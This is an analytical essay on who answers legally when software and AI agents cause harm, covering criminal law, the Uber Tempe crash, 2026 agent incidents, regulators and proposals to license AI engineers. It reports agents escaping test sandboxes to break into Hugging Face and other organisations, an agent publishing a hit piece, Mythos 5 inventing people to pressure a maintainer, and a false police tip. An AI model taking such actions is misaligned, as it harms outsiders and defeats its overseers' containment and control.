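| Strongly suspected it and avoided finding out | A programmer who stops reading logs that point to fraud | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the suspicion |
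| Knew of a serious danger and ignored it | An engineer who disables a safeguard, knowing that people could die | Sometimes, mainly when someone is killed or put in danger |
| Should have noticed a danger but did not | The staff who left old code in Knight Capital's router | Rarely |
| Could not have foreseen the harm | The builder of an agent that does something no reasonable test would reveal | No |

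This pattern makes sense because every programmer makes mistakes, and few capable people would write medical or banking software if an honest mistake could send them to prison. But it also means criminal law does little about the failures that worry people most in AI agents. Even the SEC's civil order over Knight Capital's trading error named only the firm.

A builder's knowledge is harder to prove when the agent chooses its own methods. The case against Thakkar relied on e-mails describing, step by step, how Sarao wanted the software to behave. But the builder of an AI trading agent might tell it only to make a profit. If the agent then discovered that fake orders are profitable, there would be no e-mail asking for them. Prosecutors would have a better case if the builder later saw the fake orders in the logs and left the agent running.

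### The death in Tempe

Criminal law sometimes punishes carelessness, especially when someone dies. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

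Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The county where Herzberg died had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it had passed the case to another county. In March 2019 the second county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). A likely reason is that she saw no evidence that the company had intended harm or been reckless, whereas Volkswagen's employees had planned a deception.

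Uber had nevertheless made Herzberg's safety depend on Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reports that the car's automatic emergency braking was off, to avoid erratic behaviour, and that Uber relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and considered her failure to watch the road the main cause, according to Motor Authority. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators.

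Vasquez was in the position of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person's punishment protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots even though the autopilot had disconnected and left them with confusing information.

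The term fits Vasquez only partly. She could have braked, and watching the road was her job. But people find it hard to stay alert while supervising a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and Uber could have planned for that. It was unfair that only Vasquez was convicted, since she had the least influence over how the company ran its tests.

O'Hara and Perez also said that they were being blamed for other people's decisions, but they had less reason to say so. They knew what their programs were for, and three of their more senior colleagues received longer prison sentences, including Bonventre, who was sentenced to ten years.

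### Whom a register would expose

A register could make this problem better or worse, depending on whom it listed. If Uber had needed to register one responsible person for each test car, it could have registered Vasquez, which would have made it easier to argue that she had accepted responsibility for whatever the car did. Companies could treat the supervisors of AI agents the same way. An employee who has to approve 500 of an agent's actions a day cannot check them properly, but signing each approval would make that employee easy to blame.

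If a register had named the person who decided to leave automatic braking off, investigators would have known immediately whom to question. That person might still have avoided a conviction, because prosecutors would have had to prove more than a bad decision. A professional regulator could have acted on less, as the PRA did when it fined Carlos Abarca over the TSB migration without finding that he had been dishonest or reckless. The main thing a register could add to criminal law is a moderate penalty, such as a fine or a suspension, for careless decisions that do not deserve prison.

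Companies would still be tempted to put forward somebody junior, and existing regimes differ in how well they prevent this. Missouri's engineering board held Jack Gillum responsible for his subordinate's failures as well as his own, and British rules on trading algorithms normally treat the most senior of several approvers as the accountable person. FINRA's rule covers the more junior lead developer and usually leaves out the chief technology officer. A simple safeguard for AI agents would be to register people as responsible for an agent only if they had the authority to delay its release or switch it off. Vasquez could stop the car she was operating but had no power to prevent Uber from testing it with the automatic braking off.

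## Who has answered for what AI agents did in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents harmed or intruded on outsiders, although nobody has admitted telling them to. Most of these incidents happened during tests of advanced models' capabilities. The organisations that ran the tests published accounts, so the public knows which organisations were involved, but much less about who inside them made the key decisions.

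### An agent with an anonymous owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. In February he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised but denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

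The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Its instructions included the line "Don't stand down", which either the operator or the agent had written. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

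Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without human direction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. In the first two cases, the operator both built and deployed the agent.

The operator faced few consequences. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and it went inactive on GitHub, the site where it had been submitting code. He had found clues to the operator's identity but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

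Shambaugh contrasts this with a mistake by a senior reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site, who covered the story using AI that invented quotations from Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, the site published a correction, and more than 1,300 readers commented on it. Shambaugh argues in The Shamblog that reputation can keep people honest only when others know whom to blame. He wants operators to be liable for their agents and agents to be traceable to their owners.

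### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models, while looking for the answers to the test, had got out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until four days later. After that, it was clear which organisation was responsible, because OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test itself.

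OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have. In early July agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems, but the leaders who dealt with it did not understand the wider problem. They fixed the immediate faults and let the tests resume. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

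The Merrimack Valley gas explosions had a similar cause, since one department had information that another needed. A named person in charge of containing the tests might have helped, because the team that noticed the problem in May would have known whom to tell. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The rules resemble a British senior manager's statement of responsibilities, but no regulator approves the people OpenAI chooses.

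OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training of new models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The delay probably cost OpenAI far more than a fine like Carlos Abarca's would have, but OpenAI itself decided how long the delay should last.

### Tests by Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. All three happened in exercises set up by Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding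 between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It carried on even after its written reasoning identified the company as real. In a different incident, a newer model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

None of the three victims had complained to Anthropic. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. Without Anthropic's review, these organisations might never have learned of the intrusions.

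On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into another organisation's systems during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

Anthropic was more willing than Meta to share the blame. It said either company could have prevented the incidents by checking internet access beforehand or watching the tests as they ran. It also said it would make the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and referred to its "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, an organisation works out what went wrong without punishing the staff involved, so that people will report their mistakes.

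A good argument for this approach is that people who fear blame may hide evidence. Doctors and midwives sometimes falsified death certificates for this reason, and engineers who fear for their jobs might delete a log. But a company that never asks who was careless cannot deal with an employee who is repeatedly careless. Investigators could protect people who report honest mistakes and still penalise those who knowingly skip a required check.

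In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked who could approve a test with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). A regulator with a register of responsible people would already have had that information. The senator also asked whether the team had followed internal procedures and, if not, what "accountability measures" had resulted. She requested answers by 7 September.

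### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

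In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm, but said several attempts had failed only narrowly.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the AISI case than in the OpenAI case, because both AISI and the model's developer, Anthropic, contributed to the incident. Anthropic trained Mythos 5. AISI set the task, deliberately allowed internet access and had the filters against hacking switched off. AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models became more capable, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

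But AISI had not told the model to deceive anyone, and Mythos 5 misbehaved even in some runs where the task was solvable. Reed and colleagues' test weighs each party's knowledge and control. By that test, AISI probably deserves most of the blame because it could have cut off internet access at any time, but Anthropic deserves some for how the model behaved.

### What happened to those responsible

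| Incident | Who built the model | Who ran the agent | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | Several companies | An anonymous individual | The agent went inactive |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI delayed its own research |
| Three intrusions found by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests |
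| Intrusion disclosed by Meta | Meta | Meta, with Irregular | A senator demanded an explanation |
| Attempt on a software project | Anthropic | AISI | AISI stopped the tests and tightened its controls |

The accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI do not name the people who approved or supervised the tests, or mention anyone losing a job or paying compensation. Responsibility has fallen on organisations, and individual builders have rarely been identified publicly.

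This is partly reasonable. A public statement is a poor place to judge an employee, and the first person named might have been a junior engineer who configured a server, much as Rafaela Vasquez was the only person convicted after the Uber crash. But outsiders cannot tell whether any senior person was responsible for containing these tests.

### What the Federal Trade Commission expects

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, also looks first to the business using the agent. At a Reuters event on 25 September, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that an agent could take the blame. If a tool does what someone tells it to do, he argued, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson saw no need for new laws until existing ones proved insufficient. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot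 Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his message as a warning that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility.

Ferguson's comparison fits a shop that tells an agent to write fake reviews. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well, because OpenAI told its models to solve a test and the models broke into another company. A regulator would have to argue that OpenAI should have controlled the tool better, which is a different complaint and requires evidence about the precautions OpenAI took.

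Ferguson has also been reluctant to punish companies for what other people do with their products. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that it was wrong to penalise a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC later cancelled the order. Together, his positions are harder on a business that uses an agent than on the company that supplied the agent's model.

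The FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to seek testimony from executives at leading developers. Testifying would not make an executive personally liable, but the testimony could establish who made which decisions.

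Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and what limits applied. Such logs would identify individuals inside a company even if the FTC penalised only the company.

### Why hacking law may not apply

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes breaking into a computer a crime only if a person did so intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to what agents do. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat in a test, prosecutors could have used the employee's actions as evidence of intent. When a model breaks in, they have to show that some human intended it, and OpenAI says that no human directed the Hugging Face break-in.

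A criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital is still guilty, because the criminal intended the attack. An ordinary user's guilt is harder to judge. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. A user who asks for a place in a class hasn't asked for a break-in, but would look less innocent after watching the agent do it and attending anyway.

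British law has the same gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. AISI's staff allowed their agents onto the internet, but that is not the same as intending to attack a software project.

### The gap for companies that build models

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this problem extends beyond criminal law. He warns that an agent could do what a person would be prosecuted for, but that "no one could be liable under current law" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil argues in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, that the threat of damages could restrain AI companies if the law changed (2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*). Rossini writes in the same journal that the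 remaining gaps are especially important for model developers (2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*).

The law on employees helps explain the gap. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took care in hiring and supervising them. That rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and the law does not treat software as a person who can commit one. Someone harmed by an agent therefore usually has to show that a company or an individual was careless, or that a product was defective.

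It may be fairly easy to prove that a business was careless if it gave an agent unlimited access to its customers' bank accounts. It is harder to prove that the developer of the underlying model was careless, because the developer may not have known what the agent was for. Another company probably chose the agent's tools and wrote its instructions, and the developer can argue that this company was in a better position to prevent the harm. The developers of the models behind MJ Rathbun could each have argued this with some justification, because the operator had divided the agent's work between their models.

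Other writers think it is reasonable to treat agents like any other product. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and security, argues that the developer is generally best placed to reduce an agent's risks, because the developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost of precautions across all its customers through its prices. This argument is persuasive when the fault lies in the model's training, but less so when a stranger tells the agent never to stand down and then stops paying attention. Even where developers ought to be liable, a victim has to persuade a court that they are.

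Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Anthropic, for example, could not defend itself by saying that Claude had acted alone. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case, and defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was more at fault.

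### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc's article points out that existing law may not make them liable.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard called strict liability.

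The choice between these standards might matter little for the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring, and Anthropic listed checks that could have revealed the open internet connection, so a court could find either company careless. Strict liability would make more difference when an agent does something that no reasonable test would have revealed. It would also spare victims from having to prove what a company did internally, which is hard for an outsider.

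Victims sue only if they know about the harm, know whom to sue and think it worth the trouble, however generous the legal standard. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, and Shambaugh did not know the operator's name. Hugging Face knew what had happened and who was responsible, but its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Most patients with genuine injuries never make a malpractice claim, even when they know their doctor's name, and there is no obvious reason to expect victims of AI agents to claim more often.

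On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that deals with AI, told companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Anthropic had recently disclosed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The group said it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. If companies comply, people who are harmed will at least find out about it.

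### The British position

British regulators took up the subject in October. The Information Commissioner made enquiries on the 8th, and four regulators issued a joint statement on the 30th. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which places most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal information. An individual who obtains such information without that organisation's consent can commit an offence, but only if they act knowingly or recklessly. An engineer who carelessly let an agent copy a customer database would therefore probably not be liable, though their employer might be.

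Finance is the main exception. If a bank's agent broke into another company, the regulator could check its list of senior managers to see who was responsible for that part of the bank. It would have no similar list for OpenAI, Anthropic or Irregular.

### What six American companies have promised

The most concrete American commitments so far also come from companies. On 29 September, leading AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

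An internal safety team could have helped OpenAI in May if it had known about the agent's internet access and had the authority to stop the tests. An outside auditor might have asked why the monitoring software was not running. But the companies must hire auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may spend their first weeks checking whether each company follows its own rules.

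Auditors who are both expert and independent could also be hard to find. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI with Redwood Research, another research group. Anthropic and AISI have also turned to METR for outside reviews. The FTC is now investigating METR alongside two of the companies whose conduct METR has been asked to examine. This shows how few organisations do this work, but it does not mean that METR did anything wrong.

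The Accord is voluntary, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such commitments against companies that break them. Any penalty would presumably fall on the company, since it made the promise. Some people would go further and license engineers, but the promises about safety teams and auditors do not require that.

The commitments also leave out several of those involved in this year's incidents. Irregular, AISI and the person who ran MJ Rathbun are not among the six.

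## The case for and against licensing AI engineers

The promises that American AI companies made in 2026 bind the companies but not their employees. Legal scholars, computer scientists and professional bodies have proposed going further by licensing or registering individual AI engineers.

### Five proposals

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has the most ambitious plan. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that people should need a licence, preferably a federal one, to build commercial AI products in the United States. Applicants would complete standardised training and show competence. A licensing board would decide what counts as AI engineering, and professional bodies would help it write technical and ethical rules. Engineers who broke the rules could be fined, suspended or stripped of their licence, and people harmed by an engineer's careless work could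 sue for malpractice. Academic researchers and contributors to open-source software would not need a licence, because they do not offer a product to the public.

According to Sharma, Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, suggests more narrowly that courts could treat developers of ordinary software as professionals when someone sues them, but he does not call for a licence or a board. He also doubts that a professional standard would suit AI engineers, whose field is new and has no agreed way of working.

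NiFhaolain and colleagues propose a new profession, provisionally called "AI Architect", whose members would have to sign off certain AI systems during development and deployment, and again after any substantial change. Most programmers would be unaffected. By law, an architect's professional duties would come before the employer's instructions. Architects would carry insurance against claims, as members of 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must. Governments could first require an architect for the systems they buy, which would give companies a reason to employ architects before the rule applied to everyone else.

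Before the general election of July 2024, BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, called for a broader public register of everyone with a significant role in IT, including leaders who use technology in health care and defence. Its president, Alastair Revell, wanted its Chartered status to become a licence to practise in areas such as AI, with regular renewal. BCS can already expel a member who behaves badly, but Graham Turner quotes Revell in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be 'Struck Off' Like Doctors?* as saying "we can't stop people from practising". BCS would gain members and influence from this plan, which is a reason to examine it carefully but not to reject it.

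The UK's Institute of Science and Technology (IST) runs a register for people who work with AI, but joining is voluntary, and someone who loses their registration can carry on building AI systems. A registered technician typically has a year's experience and a qualification at about A-level standard. The highest of the three grades is for people with around five years' experience and a master's-level qualification. Registrants pay £50 to £150 a year on top of the membership fee, accept a code of conduct and confirm annually that they are still practising.

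| Proposal | Who must join | What outsiders could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI | Build AI products for sale |
| Choi | Nobody | No restriction |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | People who sign off AI systems | Approve certain systems |
| BCS | Anyone with a significant role in IT | Practise in key areas such as AI |
| IST | Nobody | No restriction |

A compulsory licence will prevent much harm only if four things are true. Engineers' choices must cause a good share of the harm, and there must be a standard of careful work for them to follow. Licensed engineers must be willing to follow it even when their employers would rather they didn't, and a board must be able to punish those who ignore it.

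### Do engineers' choices cause the harm?

Sharma's best example is the software that developers rushed out during the pandemic to diagnose Covid-19 or predict how patients would fare. One team built, tested and deployed a system within four weeks, and reported that 16 hospitals were using it to screen 1,300 patients a day. A later review of 731 such models found only five that predicted patients' outcomes adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another review, of 62 models that read chest scans and X-rays, found none fit for clinical use. Developers had used poor data and made basic mistakes in training and testing.

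Better-trained engineers would have avoided some of those mistakes. Sharma treats selling the tools to hospitals as an ethical failure by engineers, but in most companies a manager decides what to sell. Some of the other harms she lists, such as scams that use cloned voices, depend mainly on what users do with the software.

Even when the fault lies in the product, many people may have contributed to it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in medical AI, where it is often unclear who is responsible for designing, buying, checking, monitoring or correcting a system. A hospital that buys a tool without testing it on its own patients shares the blame with whoever built it.

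In reply, Sharma proposes an equivalent of the engineer's seal: whoever gives final approval to an AI product would answer for all the work behind it, from collecting the training data to "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the system misbehave. This would settle whom to blame, as the seal did after the Hyatt Regency walkways fell, but it would not ensure that the approver understood the product. An engineer who builds an agent on another company's model cannot inspect how that company trained the model.

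No one can fully predict what a model will learn from its training. Nobody at Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 should invent people to pressure a software maintainer. Sharma answers that malpractice law judges care rather than results. A surgeon who operates properly has done nothing wrong if the patient dies, and an engineer who tests a model well would have the same defence if it behaved unexpectedly. That is fair to engineers, but it means the licence would do little about some of the harms that worry people most.

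Licensing could still cover decisions about testing, containment and release. Somebody chose to run OpenAI's tests without the monitoring software, and somebody at Anthropic or Irregular should have checked whether the test environment had internet access. The claim that builders' choices cause harm is much stronger for these decisions than for what a model learns.

### Is there a standard for them to meet?

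In a malpractice case, other members of the profession explain what a competent practitioner would have done. Choi doubts that AI engineers agree on enough for this to work. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, had mixed feelings about Sharma's plan and was unsure it was feasible. One of his readers commented that licensing suits fields that change slowly, because in fast-changing ones examiners end up testing skills nobody uses any more.

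Sharma argues that the field's immaturity is a reason to create a profession, because a board would force engineers to agree on some standards. Early standards could simply forbid the worst practices. Medicine has never had complete standards either, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work. Malpractice law also tolerates disagreement, so an engineer could follow a minority view that responsible experts support.

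Her model for a more detailed standard is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft rules and inviting public comment. If AI engineers had begun a similar process when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would finish in late 2028, and much of what they wrote in the first year would describe systems that few people still used.

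However, the precautions missing from this year's incidents would not have gone out of date. Checking whether a test system can reach the internet, keeping a record of changes and giving somebody the power to stop a test were good practice in 2022 and still are. Parnas's idea of examining engineers on a few lasting principles seems workable for these precautions, though not for the details of training a model.

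Professional custom can protect careless work. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry has been careless, but a court in a malpractice case must generally respect the profession's customs. Sharma presents this as a benefit for engineers, who would otherwise face juries that do not understand their work. But both OpenAI and AISI ran risky tests in 2026 without adequate live monitoring. If most organisations did the same, an engineer sued over such a test could cite that custom as a defence.

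Treating developers as professionals in court could therefore, on its own, make some of them harder to sue. Sharma's board could prevent this by requiring live monitoring before anyone could sue. Under her plan, the board's rules would probably matter more than lawsuits.

### What developers know about existing rules

In July 2026 Nanyang Technological University in Singapore announced a survey of 122 people who build medical AI in Singapore, China, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. According to the university's *Gap in AI regulation awareness among developers raises potential concerns*, most felt they should be responsible for the AI they create. They wanted to share that responsibility with users and with the organisations that supplied the data, and they wanted guidance from a government or an ethics body.

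Only 57% of the 122 developers surveyed were aware of even one regulatory framework, such as the EU's AI Act or Singapore's guidelines on AI in healthcare. Two thirds of their employers had not adopted any framework. Singapore's guidelines were the most widely used, but only 18% of respondents had implemented them, according to HLTH's *Study Finds Many Medical AI Developers in Asia and the UK Lack Regulatory Awareness* (2026). Developers described compliance as complex and time-consuming.

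This lack of knowledge is similar to what FINRA worried about among designers of trading algorithms, and it is easier to measure. It supports teaching developers the rules, which an examination would do. It is weaker evidence that patients are in danger, because the survey didn't measure whether products were safe, and a careful engineer might test for all the right problems without having heard of the AI Act.

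The answers about responsibility are encouraging, but the respondents risked nothing by giving them. Someone who accepts a share of responsibility in a questionnaire may feel differently about paying damages or losing a licence, especially when the hospital and the data supplier face neither penalty.

Senior developers knew more frameworks than junior ones, which slightly supports NiFhaolain and colleagues' plan to regulate only the people who sign. Sharma would exempt academic research, although developers in universities knew fewer frameworks than those elsewhere. That may not matter much if a licensed engineer has to check a university's prototype before a company sells it.

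### Would a licence let engineers refuse orders?

The most attractive claim in *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) is that a licence would shield engineers from upper management when they refuse orders. Sharma argues that a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently, and that an AI company likewise could not make an engineer skip checks the profession required. If the profession banned the public release of very capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to release one.

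Executives set budgets and launch dates, however, and they can replace an engineer who objects. Sharma replies that hospital boards control budgets too, but have to respect what doctors can safely do. Boards have to do so because only doctors may treat patients, so a hospital can't replace doctors who object with unlicensed staff. AI engineers would have the same power only if the law reserved some essential step for them, such as approving a release.

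Even with such a law, a large company could look for another engineer who will approve a release. Suppose it employs 20 licensed engineers and needs only one signature. If each has a 90% chance of refusing to approve a dangerous release, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will approve it is about 88%. The licence would protect the public much better if each engineer had to see earlier refusals before signing, or if the company had to report refusals to the board.

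NiFhaolain and colleagues would also make it unlawful to dismiss an architect for carrying out a professional duty. They compare architects with lawyers employed by a single company, who must still put certain duties to the public above their employer's wishes. That protection is worth having, but it wouldn't stop an employer from giving an architect duller work or passing them over for promotion.

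There is little direct evidence that a licence makes people more likely to refuse work they object to. The financial advisers who left firms before scandals may not have objected to anything, and Madoff's programmers objected but then took a raise.

Leading AI engineers have more power than most employees. Sharma expects them to be in such demand that employers will pay for their malpractice insurance. Engineers that sought after can already threaten to resign. A licence would give the most additional power to engineers who are easy to replace, but they seldom decide whether a product is ready.

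Insurance is another difficulty because engineers, like doctors, have less to fear from a lawsuit if their employer's insurer pays the damages. An insurer cannot restore a lost licence, so most of the pressure to refuse would have to come from the board. A licence might realistically help an engineer who already wanted to object and whose signature the company could not easily replace, but Sharma's claim that enforceable standards would give licensed engineers the "trump card" in development decisions seems too optimistic.

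### Would registration have prevented the Horizon scandal?

BCS based its case partly on a failure of ordinary software. From 1999, British post offices used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. Over the next 16 years, prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, charged more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches with crimes such as theft and false accounting. Some went to prison, and many lost their savings or their businesses. Fujitsu later admitted that its staff had known about errors in the system for years.

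Revell called the scandal a "powerful example" of the need for sanctions. BCS promised that, once the public inquiry had finished, it would revoke the Chartered status of any member found to have broken its code. This could affect only people who had chosen to join BCS, and losing the status would not have stopped them from working on Horizon.

Compulsory registration might have done more. An engineer who concealed a known error could have lost the right to work, and one who wanted to reveal it could have pointed to a professional duty. But the lawyers who prosecuted the cases were already licensed and had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the accused, and the prosecutions still continued for more than a decade.

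The Horizon scandal also depended on executives who kept insisting that the system was reliable. The BCS plan is better on this point because it would put such people on its register, whereas Sharma's licence covers only engineers. The scandal is a weak argument for an examination, since the people who knew about the errors did not need more training to recognise them. It is a much stronger argument for a duty to report serious faults to somebody outside the company.

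### Could a board police its own profession?

A duty to report faults achieves little if nobody acts on the reports. Sharma accepts that professional boards often perform poorly. She describes state medical boards as short of staff and money, and quotes a complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She proposes generous funding, more open proceedings, members of the public on the board, and equal numbers of practising and non-practising members. She would also let a separate agency, such as the FTC, enforce the standards.

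The research on medical boards supports giving a board more money and more members from outside the profession. Independent experts would be harder to find in AI because relatively few companies build the most advanced models. A board might ask an engineer from OpenAI to judge an engineer from Anthropic who could be a future colleague.

A board can also protect its members by keeping competitors out. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah became the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and that the state's medical board wanted the trial stopped. The board may well be right about the danger to patients, but doctors also lose work if machines can prescribe, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much self-interest affected the board's view. A board of AI engineers could cite safety to justify tests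 that only the largest companies could afford.

Sharma expects licences to increase competition, because engineers who left to start a company could take their licence with them, and investors would trust it. Investors already give large sums to engineers without one, so this benefit is probably small. She also endorses the view that the evidence against licensing is too weak to justify deregulation. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates of the losses from licensing are stronger evidence than she suggests, although they come from occupations very different from AI engineering.

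A licensing board could not reach some builders. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that anybody can download a model from anywhere in the world and run it. The board could not have suspended the person behind MJ Rathbun, because it would not have known their name. It could regulate engineers at the companies whose agents most people use, and that would still be worthwhile if those companies could not move the work abroad.

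### Making the company pay

A simpler approach is to make employers liable instead of licensing engineers. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers are asking the Food and Drug Administration to make technology companies responsible for the safety of devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The groups have an interest in saying so, because their members would otherwise bear more responsibility.

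The argument for holding the company liable is still a good one. A company usually has more money than its employees and can postpone a launch, and the victim does not have to find out which employee made the mistake.

Sharma objects that company liability comes only after somebody has been hurt, and that victims have to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine. Malpractice suits against engineers have the same two problems. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, just as an engineer does.

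Her argument is stronger when she points out that many cases against technology companies fail early. Users may have signed away their right to sue, or the company may rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. By contrast, a professional cannot use a contract to escape malpractice claims from third parties. But legislators could remove these defences for AI companies without creating a new profession.

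For the victim, the two approaches might not differ much in practice, because the company or its insurer would probably pay either way.

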